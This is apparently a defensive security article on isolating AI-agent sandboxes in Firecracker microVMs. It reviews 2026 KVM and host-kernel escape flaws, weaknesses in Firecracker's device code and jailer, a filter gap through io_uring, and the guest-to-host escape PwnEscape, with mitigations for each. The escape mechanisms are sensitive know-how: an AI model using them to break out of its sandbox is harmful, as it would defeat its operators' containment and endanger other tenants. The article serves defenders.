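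**ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)**, from June, is a virtual machine escape on Arm processors. KVM can emulate an Interrupt Translation Service (ITS), the part of an Arm interrupt controller that handles interrupts sent as messages, such as those from PCI devices. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46316* explains that concurrent operations could each give up the same reference to a cached entry, causing KVM to release the entry while it was still in use. The code was vulnerable from April 2024 until 5 June 2026. An attacker needs control of the guest kernel but apparently not nested virtualization, which isn't among the conditions Kim lists in *ITScape*.

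Kim's demonstration of ITScape ran code in the host kernel, so Red Hat understates the problem when it describes the main effect as instability or denial of service. The demonstration used a test program on the host to set up the guest, so it was not a complete attack from a rented machine. Kim says a real-world exploit exists but is withholding it.

KVM emulates an ITS only on request, so a Firecracker guest can't reach one unless Firecracker creates it. Nanos (2026), in *When the bug is real but the path isn't*, uses ITScape to argue for minimal runtimes, in which a guest may have no path to a flaw in the host kernel. The original Firecracker had no PCI support and little use for an ITS. Firecracker now supports PCI, so operators with Arm hosts should check whether their version creates one.

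**Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)**, from August, is another shadow-paging bug. When KVM runs short of shadow pages, it discards some to make room. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64561* (2026) explains that KVM checked whether a guest's top-level table was still valid before this step, which could itself invalidate the table. The fix moves the check after the step. The attacker needs nesting and control of the guest kernel. Kim adds in *Zapscape* that on Intel the guest must also be able to choose between four- and five-level second-stage tables, so fewer Intel hosts were exposed. The code was vulnerable from July 2020 to 21 July 2026. The Hacker News (2026) advised administrators who offer nesting to untrusted guests to install a fixed kernel.

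| Flaw | Public since | Processors | Faulty part of KVM | Does the guest need nesting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-29657 | 2021 | AMD | Nesting settings | Yes |
| Amazon's fuzzing find | March 2026 | Intel, AMD | Shadow paging | Yes, unless EPT or NPT is off |
| CVE-2026-46113 | May 2026 | Intel, AMD | Shadow paging | Yes, unless EPT or NPT is off |
| ITScape | June 2026 | Arm | Interrupt controller | Not a listed condition |
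| Januscape | July 2026 | Intel, AMD | Shadow paging | Yes, unless EPT or NPT is off |
| Zapscape | August 2026 | AMD, some Intel | Shadow paging | Yes |

### Google's reward for an escape

Google (2024) launched kvmCTF, a reward programme for attacks on KVM, in June 2024. Participants book a time slot, log in to a guest on a host that Google runs, and try to attack the host. A successful attack yields a "flag", a piece of data that proves it. The rewards were:

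- $250,000 for a full escape
- $100,000 for writing to any host memory address the attacker chooses
- $50,000 for reading any chosen address
- $50,000 for a relative write, which reaches only memory at some offset from a fixed starting point
- $20,000 for a denial of service
- $10,000 for a relative read

For some of the lower levels, participants can choose a host with KASAN, a kernel feature that detects invalid memory accesses. Triggering KASAN counts as proof of a memory error, so participants don't have to build a complete exploit.

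To earn a reward from Google, an attack must use a flaw in KVM that is not yet public. According to Dark Reading, bugs in QEMU and attacks that start from the host don't qualify, and Google pays only for the final result, not for the steps leading to it.

Kim used Januscape in the contest before it was public, and Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that Google paid the full reward. Since Januscape needs nesting or shadow paging, Google's test guest must have had one or the other. The result is strong evidence against the security of KVM as large clouds offer it, but most Firecracker guests should be able to reach less of KVM.

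### What few public escapes prove

The shortage of public KVM escapes does not prove that KVM is secure, as Januscape showed in 2026. That flaw sat in the kernel for 16 years while few escapes were made public. Few people have the skill to look for such flaws, and those who find one may have good reason to keep it secret. An unpublished escape is worth at least the $250,000 Google offers, and an attacker who uses one has no reason to announce it.

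The flaws of 2026 also don't prove that KVM has become less safe. One researcher found three of them, two in code that others had already been examining and repairing that spring. Once someone finds a new type of mistake, similar ones are easier to spot. Kim expects more KVM flaws and advises operators to set up a patching process they can sustain.

For Firecracker, the location of the flaws matters more than their number. Every Intel and AMD escape in the table requires either a guest with nesting or a host that doesn't use EPT or NPT. This is good evidence that nesting is the most dangerous part of KVM to expose to an attacker. It is weaker evidence that the rest of KVM is sound, because researchers' success with nesting has given them less reason to look elsewhere, and ITScape came through an interrupt controller instead.

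### Which settings remove code from the guest's reach?

The most useful setting is the kvm_intel and kvm_amd kernel module option nested=0, which turns off nesting for every guest on the host. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, recommended it to Ubuntu users waiting for a fixed kernel. EPT or NPT must stay on, as it is by default, because without it ordinary guests use shadow paging even when nesting is off.

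Operators often treat disabling nesting as a temporary measure. Later in July, Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) told operators who had disabled nesting to turn it back on and install the new kernel instead. The new kernel fixed Januscape, but Kim demonstrated Zapscape on Linux 7.1.3, the first release in its series with that fix. An operator who followed the advice on AMD hosts and offered nesting to guests was vulnerable again. It is better to install the update and leave nesting off unless someone needs it.

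A CPU template that hides VMX or SVM protects guests in the same way, but only those that use it, and mistakes are easy to make. According to a Red Hat issue report, customers of the company's virtualisation platform did not know that their guests had VMX. Operators can check for either feature by starting a clean guest and looking for "vmx" or "svm" in its list of processor features.

Turning nesting off for the whole host also helps if an attacker takes over the Firecracker process. Firecracker needs access to /dev/kvm, so the attacker may be able to call KVM directly and create a guest with nesting, even if the template disables it. Firecracker's seccomp filter should make this difficult. Kim notes that these flaws are easier to exploit from a host program than from a guest. On Red Hat's distribution, any local user can open /dev/kvm, so operators should restrict it to the accounts that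 run virtual machines.

Users lose the ability to run hardware-assisted virtual machines inside the sandbox, though many coding tasks don't require it. An agent could no longer use Kata Containers, which puts each container in its own small virtual machine, or test an Android app in an emulator at a reasonable speed. Software emulation still works but is very slow.

Cloud providers have more reason to leave nesting on, because their customers run Firecracker in rented virtual machines. Oracle supports this on some machine types. Amazon's EC2 used to require renting a whole physical server, but Classmethod's *[Update] I tried nested virtualization which is now available* reports that since February 2026 EC2 has also offered nesting on its newer Intel machines, which are far cheaper. A sandbox company that rents such a machine can still set nested=0 inside it. Its microVMs will run as before,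 but the agents in them won't be able to start microVMs of their own.

iximiuz Labs keeps Firecracker without nesting as its default and offers Cloud Hypervisor, with nesting, to users who ask for it. A company that runs agents could do the same on separate hosts, so that the next flaw in shadow paging would not put every tenant at risk.

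## What can go wrong in Firecracker and its virtual devices?

An attacker who can't find a flaw in KVM can look for one in Firecracker's device code, though the jailer should limit the damage from exploiting it. In 2026, AWS fixed flaws in both the device code and the jailer.

### A longer list of devices

Articles about Firecracker often give it five devices, but by version 1.16, released in June 2026, it had at least eleven.

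| Device | Purpose |
|---|---|
| virtio-block | A disk, stored as a file on the host |
| virtio-net | A network card, connected to a tap device |
| virtio-vsock | A direct channel between guest and host |
| virtio-balloon | Returns unused guest memory to the host and reports memory statistics |
| virtio-rng | Random numbers |
| virtio-pmem | A host file that the guest can use as if it were memory |
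| virtio-mem | Memory that the host can add or remove while the guest runs |
| Serial port | A text console |
| Keyboard controller | Lets the guest reset the machine |
| VMGenID | Tells the guest that it has resumed from a snapshot |
| VMClock | Also signals a resume, and may later carry clock information |

According to Firecracker's release notes, version 1.14.0 added virtio-pmem and virtio-mem in December 2025, and version 1.15.0 added VMClock in March 2026. Firecracker also has a vhost-user variant of the disk, in which a separate host program handles the guest's requests. Firecracker introduced this variant as a preview that was not for production use.

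Firecracker can also run a small metadata service that lets the guest fetch settings over its network card. Firecracker answers these requests itself, so it contains code that parses TCP packets from the guest. Version 1.15.0 fixed a mistake in how that code checked the length of one field.

Each virtual device adds code that reads data from the guest. Most devices exist only if the operator's software requests them, so an operator who leaves out virtio-mem, for example, avoids its flaws. Some devices also need limits. A guest that prints endlessly to its serial port could fill a log file on the host, and Firecracker 1.16.0 added an optional limit on that output.

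The guest sets up each virtio device through a group of registers, which Firecracker can present in two ways, called transports. The default transport, MMIO (memory-mapped I/O), places the registers at guest-physical addresses that have no memory behind them. Version 1.13.0 added the other transport, PCI, which operators have to enable with `--enable-pci`. Version 1.16.0 added preview support for plugging PCI devices into a running microVM.

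### A disk request, entry by entry

All the virtio devices exchange requests with the guest through queues in shared memory. Kani (2022), an AWS project building a tool to prove properties of Rust programs, gives the example of a guest that reads 2,048 bytes from its disk, starting at sector 5. A sector is 512 bytes, so the data begins 2,560 bytes into the disk image.

1. The guest's driver sets aside three buffers in guest memory. The first contains the request itself ("read, sector 5"). The second is an empty space of 2,048 bytes for the data, and the third is a single byte for the result.
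2. The driver describes each buffer in the descriptor table, an array with 16 bytes per entry. An entry gives the buffer's address, its length, whether the device may write to it, and the number of the next entry in the chain. In the example, the chain runs from entry 7 to entry 12 to entry 20.
3. The driver puts the number 7 in the available ring, a list of requests that are ready, and notifies the device.
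4. Firecracker follows the chain from entry 7, checks it, copies the data from the disk image into the second buffer and writes the result into the third.
5. Firecracker puts the number 7 in the used ring, a list of finished requests, and normally sends the guest an interrupt.

A write works the same way, except that the second buffer already contains the data and the device may only read it.

The table, both rings and all three buffers are in guest memory. Firecracker's threat model, quoted in Kani (2023), treats every virtual processor's thread as running untrusted code from the moment it starts, so Firecracker has to work safely whatever that memory contains.

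The number in the available ring might lie beyond the end of the table, which has at most 256 entries. Entry 20 might point back to entry 7, creating an endless loop, but Firecracker stops following the chain after a fixed number of steps. The request might specify a sector past the end of the disk, or provide a data buffer that the device is only allowed to read. The most dangerous mistakes involve addresses and lengths.

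### One bounds check

Firecracker sets aside a block of its own memory for the guest. To access a guest-physical address, it finds the matching position in that block. The process's other data may lie just after the block.

Suppose a guest has 512 MiB of memory starting at address 0. In hexadecimal, the usual notation for addresses, 512 MiB is 0x20000000 bytes, so the last valid address is 0x1FFFFFFF. The guest submits a buffer that starts at 0x1FFFF000 and has a length of 0x2000, or 8,192 bytes. The start is valid, but the end is not:

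0x1FFFF000 + 0x2000 = 0x20001000

The buffer extends 0x1000 bytes (4,096) past the end of guest memory, so Firecracker must refuse the request. If it checked only the start address, a disk read would overwrite those 4,096 bytes of Firecracker's memory with attacker-chosen data from the guest's disk. A disk write would copy those bytes onto the disk, where the guest could read them.

Adding the start and the length can also go wrong. Addresses have 64 bits, so if the start is close to the largest possible value, the sum can wrap round to a small number that looks valid. It is safer to check that the start is below 0x20000000 and then compare the length with the remaining space. Here 0x1000 bytes remain and the guest asked for 0x2000, so the check fails without any addition.

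Large guests complicate this because their memory is split into two regions, with a gap between them for device registers. A buffer could start in the first region and end in the second, with valid memory addresses at both ends but invalid ones in the gap.

A correct check doesn't protect Firecracker if the guest can change the values afterwards. A second virtual processor might replace the length just after Firecracker has approved it. Allowing this would be the same kind of mistake as CVE-2021-29657 in KVM, and the remedy is the same. Firecracker copies a table entry into its own memory, then checks and uses only the copy. It doesn't matter if the guest changes the data in a disk write, because Firecracker stores those bytes without interpreting them.

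### CVE-2026-5747, an error in the PCI transport

The most serious Firecracker flaw of 2026 involved a queue's settings. Before using a device, the driver writes to the device's registers to specify where the descriptor table and rings are and how many entries they have. It then sets a status called DRIVER_OK, and Firecracker activates the device. The settings should not change after that, but the PCI transport still let the guest change them, and Firecracker could then write outside the memory it was supposed to use.

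AWS's 7 April bulletin, *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), lists versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0 as affected on both Intel/AMD and Arm processors, so the flaw had been in the PCI code since its first release. An attacker with root in the guest could crash the Firecracker process or possibly run code on the host. Running code required further conditions, "such as the use of a custom guest kernel or specific snapshot configurations". The AI company Anthropic reported the flaw, and AWS said none of its own services were affected.

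OSV's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 out of 10 and classes it as both a division by zero and an out-of-bounds write. The division probably involves the queue's size, which a program can use to calculate where a ring starts over. If a guest set the size to zero, the division would cause a crash.

Requiring root offers little protection in an agent sandbox, because providers often grant it. Requiring a custom guest kernel may be a real obstacle if the operator supplies the kernel and prevents root from loading code into it. But Vercel and Ghosh both assume that the attacker controls the guest kernel, and a design based on that assumption shouldn't rely on the kernel requirement for protection.

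The default MMIO transport was safe because it already enforced the order of the setup steps. The fix, included in Firecracker 1.14.4 and 1.15.1, makes the PCI transport do the same. According to the 1.14.4 release notes, the PCI transport now rejects changes to a queue's settings except between feature negotiation and setting DRIVER_OK. It also prevents a guest from setting up a device again after a failed reset. Operators who can't upgrade can return to MMIO by removing the --enable-pci option, though disk and network access may become slower.

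Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that self-hosted E2B still defaulted to a build of Firecracker 1.14.1 in late May, almost seven weeks after the bulletin. An installation was vulnerable only if it used PCI and the build lacked the fix.

### Older and smaller device flaws

An earlier flaw in the vsock device had a simpler cause, a buffer overflow. According to Kani, a malicious guest could use it to read and write part of the Firecracker process's heap, the memory where a program keeps much of its working data. Vsock was one of the few devices considered useful enough to include in Firecracker, but this bug was among the most dangerous in the project's history.

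Version 1.14.4 also fixed three less serious problems that a guest could trigger:

- A request to virtio-rng could make Firecracker allocate more host memory than the guest had provided for the answer. Several table entries can point to the same buffer, so each may pass its bounds check while the total is enormous. Firecracker now limits each request to 64 KiB.
- An oversized entry in a balloon statistics report could briefly stall the thread that serves all of the microVM's devices. This required the operator to have switched on regular statistics.
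- After virtio-mem removed some of a guest's memory, the guest could in some cases still access it, although Firecracker considered it free. The error occurred when the memory did not line up with the larger blocks that Firecracker registers with KVM.

None of the three received a CVE number, which is one reason a count of published vulnerabilities is so uninformative. The stall harms only the guest that causes it, but the memory problem could affect other tenants on the host. The virtio-mem error is the most worrying because the memory KVM lets a guest access can then differ from what Firecracker has recorded as accessible.

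One virtual device can also starve others without any memory error. Firecracker 1.13.0 fixed a bug that let a microVM's disk do this to the microVM's other devices if the underlying drive was slow enough.

### What Rust prevents

The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory. It rejects ordinary code that could use memory after releasing it or change the same data from two threads at once. A Rust program that tries to read past the end of an array panics, meaning it deliberately stops instead of reading whatever comes next. In a VMM, this often turns a possible takeover into a crash of the attacker's own microVM.

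But a VMM can't be written entirely in ordinary Rust. Guest memory is a block of raw bytes that code outside the program can change at any moment, and the compiler can't check that code. Programmers have to access guest memory in sections marked "unsafe", where they are responsible for some of the safety checks. Firecracker uses functions that check the bounds before each access, so most device code doesn't need to handle raw pointers. A mistake inside those functions, or in code that bypasses them, can still corrupt memory. The vsock overflow must have involved unsafe code, because ordinary Rust would have stopped it.

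*Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by AWS engineers, names two other things that the compiler can't prove: that a program will never panic, and that it does what its designers intended. CVE-2026-5747 shows how a program that doesn't do what its designers intended can lead to a memory error. The language gives programmers no way to tell the compiler that a guest must not change a queue's settings after DRIVER_OK. They had to write that check themselves, and it was missing from the PCI transport.

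### What the proofs cover

AWS uses Kani to look for the mistakes that Rust allows. An ordinary test runs a function on one input, whereas Kani treats the input as unknown. It turns the program and the desired property into a logical formula, then uses a solver to search for any input that violates the property. If none exists, the property holds for every input that the model covers. A proof harness is the small program that sets up such a check.

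The virtio standard requires a request to list the buffers that the device may read before those it may write. In the 2022 example, Kani's engineers wanted to prove that Firecracker rejects any disk request that breaks this rule. The code reads up to three table entries and one request header, each 16 bytes long, so there are 2^512 possible inputs. Kani covered them all in a few seconds. When the engineers removed one of Firecracker's checks as a test, Kani reported the error.

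The engineers replaced the functions that access guest memory with a simplified model that could return any value. The proof therefore showed that the code parsing the request followed that rule, but not that the bounds checks worked.

By August 2023 the Firecracker team was running 27 harnesses on every code change, which took about 15 minutes. They had found six bugs, five of them in the rate limiter, which stops one microVM from using more than its share of the disk or network. The limiter keeps a bucket of tokens that refills at a fixed rate, and each byte transferred uses one token.

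Most of the five bugs were minor, but the worst let a guest exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. Suppose two tokens arrive every 3 nanoseconds, and 11 nanoseconds have passed. The guest should receive seven tokens, which take 10.5 nanoseconds to produce. Firecracker rounded this time down to 10, so it could count half a nanosecond twice. The developers had written a proof by hand that the code was correct, but the proof also contained a rounding mistake. They fixed the code by rounding up.

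The sixth bug was in the virtio code. A guest could make part of a queue overlap the gap in guest memory, which crashed Firecracker while the guest was booting. AWS's *How Open Source Projects are Using Kani to Write Better Software* describes the proofs as a complement to the project's existing tests, which is fair. The proofs catch errors that tests would almost certainly miss, but only in the functions and properties that someone has chosen to verify.

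Even simple code can be too hard to check fully. Delmas and colleagues tried to check the function that Firecracker's rate limiter uses to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The full check on 64-bit numbers did not finish within an hour. A version with extra annotations took about half a second, but it guaranteed to other code only that the answer is positive, not that it divides both numbers.

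The harnesses still run on every change, and they were already doing so when the PCI transport introduced CVE-2026-5747. The queue harness published in 2023 assumes that the queue starts with a valid layout. It also uses fixed addresses for the queue's parts and a single region of memory, because the calculation would otherwise become too large. A proof that assumes a valid layout cannot detect code elsewhere in the program that lets the guest make the layout invalid later.

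Outsiders know less about how Firecracker is fuzzed. The Kani project mentions fuzzing as one of Firecracker's defences, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public fuzzer in its repository and no academic study of fuzzing it. They think AWS probably does it internally. gVisor has a public fuzzer that runs continuously, and Cloud Hypervisor includes fuzzing code in its repository. Operators can't tell from the public record whether newer Firecracker features such as virtio-mem have had much fuzzing, which is a reason to enable them only where an agent needs them.

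### Inside the jail

An attacker who takes over the Firecracker process must still get past whatever the jailer set up before the guest started. The jailer starts as root because ordinary users can't do most of its work. According to Firecracker's documentation, it first checks the paths it was given and closes any open files except its standard input and output. It then creates a folder for the microVM and copies the Firecracker program into it.

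antiTree (2026), a blogger on sandbox security, describes the rest in *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense*. The jailer makes the folder the root of the process's file system, using a feature called chroot, so that paths outside it no longer exist for Firecracker. It also confines the process with namespaces and control groups (cgroups), as container software does. Finally, the jailer switches to an unprivileged user account and replaces itself with Firecracker. No privileged jailer remains for the attacker to target.

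Firecracker applies its own system-call filters. According to its documentation, each type of thread has a separate filter, and the filters for the virtual processors and the VMM thread take effect just before guest code runs. Debug builds have no default filters, which makes them unsuitable for production. But all the threads share memory, so an attacker who controls one may be able to make another carry out a system call that the first is not allowed to make.

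An attacker who controls the Firecracker process has everything Firecracker needed to run, including the disk image, the tap device and access to KVM. Firecracker's rate limiters no longer help because they are part of that process, so only the control group limits remain. As long as each microVM has its own folder and user account, the attacker should not be able to read another tenant's disk image or send signals to another tenant's microVM. If two microVMs share an account, the host kernel treats their owners as the same user.

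These protections apply only if the operator uses them. The self-hosted E2B installation, for instance, ran Firecracker as root instead of under an unprivileged account, and a process with root privileges can often escape a chroot.

### Flaws in the jailer

The jailer handles files as root, so a mistake in it can damage the host it is meant to protect. AWS announced one such mistake, CVE-2026-1386, on 23 January 2026. If someone had placed a symbolic link (a file that points to another path) at the destination where the jailer copies the Firecracker program, the jailer followed the link and overwrote the file it pointed to.

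According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), the attacker had to be a local user on the host with permission to write to the jailer's folders, the folders had to exist before the jailer started, and the jailer had to run as root. The severity was 6 out of 10. The attacker could choose which file to overwrite, which is enough to disable a host, but apparently could not choose the new contents, because the jailer was copying a program.

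A guest could not meet these conditions by itself. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) says its own services were safe because they restrict access to the host and the jailer folder. The flaw affected versions up to 1.13.1 and version 1.14.0, and AWS fixed it in 1.13.2 and 1.14.1. AWS advised operators who couldn't upgrade to make the folder accessible only to a trusted user. Version 1.15.0 forbids symbolic and hard links at the destination.

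A few months later, in pull request 5956, AWS fixed a similar mistake that affected only Arm (aarch64) hosts. Only the Arm version of the jailer includes the affected code, which copied information about the processor into a file in the jail and then, in a separate step, made the unprivileged account the file's owner. Both steps followed symbolic links without checking that they led to the intended file. An attacker who could replace the file with a link at the right moment could have made the jailer, running as root, write to another file or give the unprivileged account ownership of it.

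The attacker again needed write access to the jail folder while the jailer was running, and antiTree did not find a way to break out. But the two flaws matter more if an operator reuses folders, because a compromised Firecracker process can write to parts of its own jail and might leave a link there for the next jailer to follow as root. According to the documentation, every microVM should have a unique identifier, and therefore a new folder. Operators should enforce this, and delete the old folder when a microVM ends.

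### A gap in the system-call filter

antiTree's main criticism concerns io_uring, a Linux feature for fast input and output. Instead of making one system call per operation, a program writes a batch of requests into memory that it shares with the kernel. The filter checks the call that submits the batch but not the operations inside it. Firecracker's filter blocks the system call that creates a symbolic link, for instance, but an attacker could request the same operation through io_uring.

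Firecracker's system-call filter allows io_uring because the optional "async" mode for disks uses it. That mode was introduced in version 1.0 and was still a developer preview four years later. Most operators therefore run with a weaker filter to support a feature they don't use.

How much the attacker gains is less clear. The operations still run under the unprivileged account and inside the chroot, so io_uring can't open files that those layers block. But it exposes more of the host kernel, and its code has a poor security record. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list three io_uring flaws from 2023 and 2024 that belong to a class of flaws attackers have used to gain root.

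Firecracker also uses a feature of io_uring that restricts the operations a program may request. antiTree considers it ineffective here, probably because the restrictions apply only to the queue that Firecracker created, and an attacker could create a new one. It would be better for the filter to block io_uring when the operator uses the ordinary disk mode. Firecracker reads its filter rules from JSON files, so an operator can build a stricter filter, but must then test it against each new version of Firecracker.

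The count of 55 allowed system calls therefore makes the filter look tighter than it is. antiTree makes the same point about system-call filters in general, noting that a single permitted call can give access to many blocked operations.

### Why the jail fails with the kernel

The host kernel records the process's user account, root folder and namespaces, enforces the control groups and runs the system-call filter. An attacker who can write to arbitrary kernel memory can change those records to give the process root privileges, or ignore the process and read another tenant's memory directly.

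The filter also doesn't stop a guest from reaching a flaw such as Januscape, because the guest triggers the error through KVM's normal handling of guest memory, and Firecracker makes only the calls it needs to run any guest. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* also treats KVM's defences as separate from Firecracker's containment.

The jail is more useful against an attacker who controls Firecracker but has not yet found a kernel flaw. That attacker has to find one through the system calls and devices the jail still allows. A guest that has not broken Firecracker can still reach the host kernel by a narrower route, through the packets and disk writes that Firecracker passes on.

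## How can a guest reach host kernel code outside KVM?

Firecracker turns a guest's disk writes and packets into ordinary host operations, so data the attacker chose reaches the host's file systems, network stack and block layer (the code that queues reads and writes for the physical drives). The attacker doesn't have to break KVM or Firecracker first. In October 2026, a flaw called PwnEscape showed that a guest could take over a host this way.

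### From the guest to the drive and the network

A disk write gives the attacker few ways to attack the host kernel. The guest chooses the write's position, length, contents and timing, and Firecracker checks the position and length. The host's file system looks up which blocks of the physical drive hold that part of the disk image. The new data usually waits in the host's page cache until the block layer sends it to the drive. None of this code interprets the contents, so the main danger is the amount of data.

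A packet is riskier because the host has to read its headers to decide what to do with it, and the attacker may have written every byte of them. The packet also comes with separate time-saving instructions for the host.

Some of these instructions concern the checksum, a two-byte number that TCP uses to detect damaged data. The sender adds up the contents of the packet and stores the result in the TCP header, and the receiver repeats the sum. This takes processor time, and many physical network cards can do it in hardware. A guest's driver can therefore leave the checksum unfinished for the virtual network card to complete, which is called checksum offload. A short virtio header in front of the packet holds the instructions, which are mainly two numbers: where to start adding, and how far from there to store the result.

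In a typical TCP packet, the Ethernet header takes up the first 14 bytes and the IPv4 header the next 20. The TCP header then starts at byte 34, counting from zero, and its checksum field starts 16 bytes later. A correct driver supplies the numbers 34 and 16, and the checksum goes into bytes 50 and 51.

The virtio header can also request segmentation offload. The guest hands over up to 64 KB of data as one packet, and the host or its network card splits it into up to about 45 packets of normal size. The guest supplies the packet type and the size of the pieces.

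A packet on its way out of a Firecracker guest passes through these steps:

1. The guest's driver queues the virtio header together with the packet, and Firecracker passes both to the tap device.
2. The tap driver copies the packet into host kernel memory and stores the checksum and segmentation instructions with it.
3. The host's network code validates the IPv4 header, applies the operator's firewall rules and chooses where to send the packet.
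4. The kernel puts off the checksum for as long as it can, in case a physical card can finish it. If the kernel has to break the packet into fragments, for example, it must finish the checksum itself.

### PwnEscape

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999) is a flaw in how the host kernel handled those checksum instructions. The kernel did not check that the starting position was beyond the IPv4 header, so a guest could supply one inside it. The kernel validated the header before it finished the checksum, then wrote the two-byte result over part of the header. Later code still treated the header as valid. An IPv4 header contains lengths, and code that relies on a false length can read or write outside the packet.

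The mistake resembles CVE-2021-29657 in KVM, where the guest could change data after KVM had checked it. With PwnEscape, the host kernel made the change itself, on the guest's instructions.

Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found the flaw through Vercel's bounty programme. In *PwnEscape*, Yibelo describes setting out to learn how much a guest could influence the host kernel without exploiting KVM. According to Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026), Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, called the flaw a "KVM 0day" in the first public announcement on 3 October, but the details released on 15 October placed it in the networking code. Turning off nested virtualisation in response to the announcement would not have protected operators from it.

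The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) distinguishes Yibelo's results on Vercel's production sandboxes from those in a laboratory. On the production sandboxes, Yibelo demonstrated only a memory leak, which Vercel confirmed. Each packet the guest sent could leak about 32 bytes of host memory, and the guest could repeat this indefinitely. Collecting a gigabyte would take about 34 million packets, or roughly nine hours at a thousand packets a second. Kernel memory can contain other tenants' data, but Vercel said that no report in the programme showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data.

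Yibelo demonstrated the crash and the takeover only on private machines set up to match Vercel's. Two packets were enough to crash a host and every sandbox on it. Yibelo also gained root on a host from inside a guest, but stressed that this was "not a claim of root command execution in any vendor's production environment".

The leak proves that Vercel's hosts were running the faulty code, so the crash seen in the laboratory would very likely have worked in production too. The takeover is less certain, because attacks that corrupt kernel memory often depend on the exact kernel build and on what else the machine is doing. The Russian technology news site OpenNET reported that pwn.ai demonstrated the attack on Firecracker itself in November and ran code as root on the host.

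The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. They listed the attack as local, meaning that the attacker must already be running code in a guest and can't just send packets to the host from the internet. This requirement gives little protection to a company that rents out sandboxes, since its attackers start inside a guest. The Hacker News knew of no real-world attacks when it reported the flaw.

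For Firecracker operators, PwnEscape is more serious than any of the KVM escapes on Intel and AMD processors. Those required nested virtualisation or a host without EPT or NPT. PwnEscape needed only control of a guest whose packets entered the host's IPv4 code, and most agent sandboxes have a network card. The jail did not help, because Firecracker behaved normally throughout. So the network stack, like KVM, is an exception to Andronchik and Lokhmakov's rule that an escape also requires a flaw in the VMM.

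### A partial fix

Michael S. Tsirkin, an engineer at Red Hat, wrote the fix, which adds a check at five places in the networking code. Before the kernel completes a checksum, it now checks that the starting position is not inside the IPv4 header.

In the kernel's record of the change, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026), Tsirkin calls it "a defence in depth measure" and adds, "We really shouldn't allow such packets in". Tsirkin was planning a fuller check at the point where packets enter the kernel, but it needed more work. Until the kernel has that check, the bad instructions can still enter the network stack, and safety depends on having found every place that acts on them.

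On 10 December 2025, ten months before PwnEscape became public, Luo (2025) proposed a patch for a similar problem in *skb_checksum_help*, the function that completes checksums. As the kernel works through a packet, it moves a marker past each header it has finished with. The checksum's starting position does not move, so it can end up behind the marker. Luo pointed out that the function did not check for this and could access memory outside the intended range. Luo treated this as an ordinary bug and did not present it as a way to escape a virtual machine.

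Some operators had to wait for a production-ready fix. On 16 October, the day after the details came out, AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) announced that AlmaLinux 8, 9 and 10 were affected and that patched kernels were available for testing, but not yet for production. Operators on these versions had to either keep running a kernel with a publicly known escape or install one that AlmaLinux was still asking volunteers to test.

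### Other crashes through the tap device

Two other 2026 flaws involved the instructions that travel with a packet. Zhang (2026) reported in *Linux kernel*, an August message to a security mailing list, that a guest could crash its host through a tap device. The driver tried to interpret these instructions, held in the virtio header, before it had recorded which network device the packet belonged to. It then followed a null pointer, which halted the host kernel.

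Developers had already fixed this mistake once, as CVE-2022-50073, but only in one of the two functions that accept packets from a guest. The other function, which handles packets in batches, still had the flaw. By the time of Zhang's message, the main kernel source contained a fix for the second function, but the flaw had no CVE number yet, so an operator who chose updates from lists of CVEs would have missed the fix.

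Zhang's demonstration used QEMU with vhost-net, a kernel module that processes a guest's packets inside the host kernel instead of in the VMM, and macvtap, a type of tap device attached directly to a network card. Firecracker doesn't use vhost-net, so its guests can't follow this route. Zhang warned that other users of tap devices might be able to send malformed packets that crash the driver, but showed no such case. People who run Kata Containers or ordinary QEMU machines have more reason to worry.

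The second flaw involved segmentation instructions. A sender can split a packet into fragments, which the receiver reassembles. According to Red Hat's bug tracker entry *CVE-2026-80590 kernel*, fragments could carry leftover segmentation instructions into the reassembled packet, where they no longer made sense. The developer of the fix tested four kinds of packet, including one sent through a tap device, and each crashed an unpatched kernel. The fix clears the instructions from every fragment before reassembly, and a kernel with the fix delivered all four packets intact.

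All three flaws arose because the host kernel relied on information that did not match the packet it described. The offload instructions are therefore a good place to look for ways to reduce the attack surface.

### When the host answers the guest

Most of a guest's packets only pass through the host, which doesn't take part in the TCP connection. But if the guest can connect to a program on the host, such as a metadata server, a package cache or an egress filter's proxy, the host's own TCP code handles the connection and tracks its state. The guest may then be able to exploit flaws in that code that administrators normally think of as threats from the internet.

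Two such flaws became public in the autumn of 2026. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) describes a use-after-free that Anthropic exploited to run commands as root on servers using Multipath TCP, an extension that lets one connection use several network routes. Ubuntu and Red Hat had no fixes at the time. The Hacker News' *Red Hat Patches 9.8-Rated Linux TCP RCE Flaw While Ubuntu Releases Fixes* (2026) reports that Red Hat released a fix in November, while Ubuntu was still testing fixes for three long-term releases.

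The other flaw, NoisyTCP (CVE-2026-99288), lets an attacker crash a kernel by sending TCP packets to any port where a program is listening. AlmaLinux's *NoisyTCP (CVE-2026-99288)* (2026) attributes the flaw to a race condition, in which the result depends on the order of two operations, and says the attacker needs no account or password.

Neither report mentions virtual machines. But if a guest can reach a listening port on an unpatched host, the microVM wouldn't stop it from sending the packets for NoisyTCP. The other flaw would also require the host program to accept Multipath TCP. An operator can remove this route by blocking connections from guests to the host, except to the few services the guests need. Firecracker's own metadata service isn't affected, because Firecracker answers those requests itself.

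### Eight attacks that use forwarded operations

*Attacks are Forwarded* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of how guests can abuse ordinary host operations, a technique it calls operation forwarding. It tested containers running inside microVMs, on Firecracker and on Kata Containers with QEMU.

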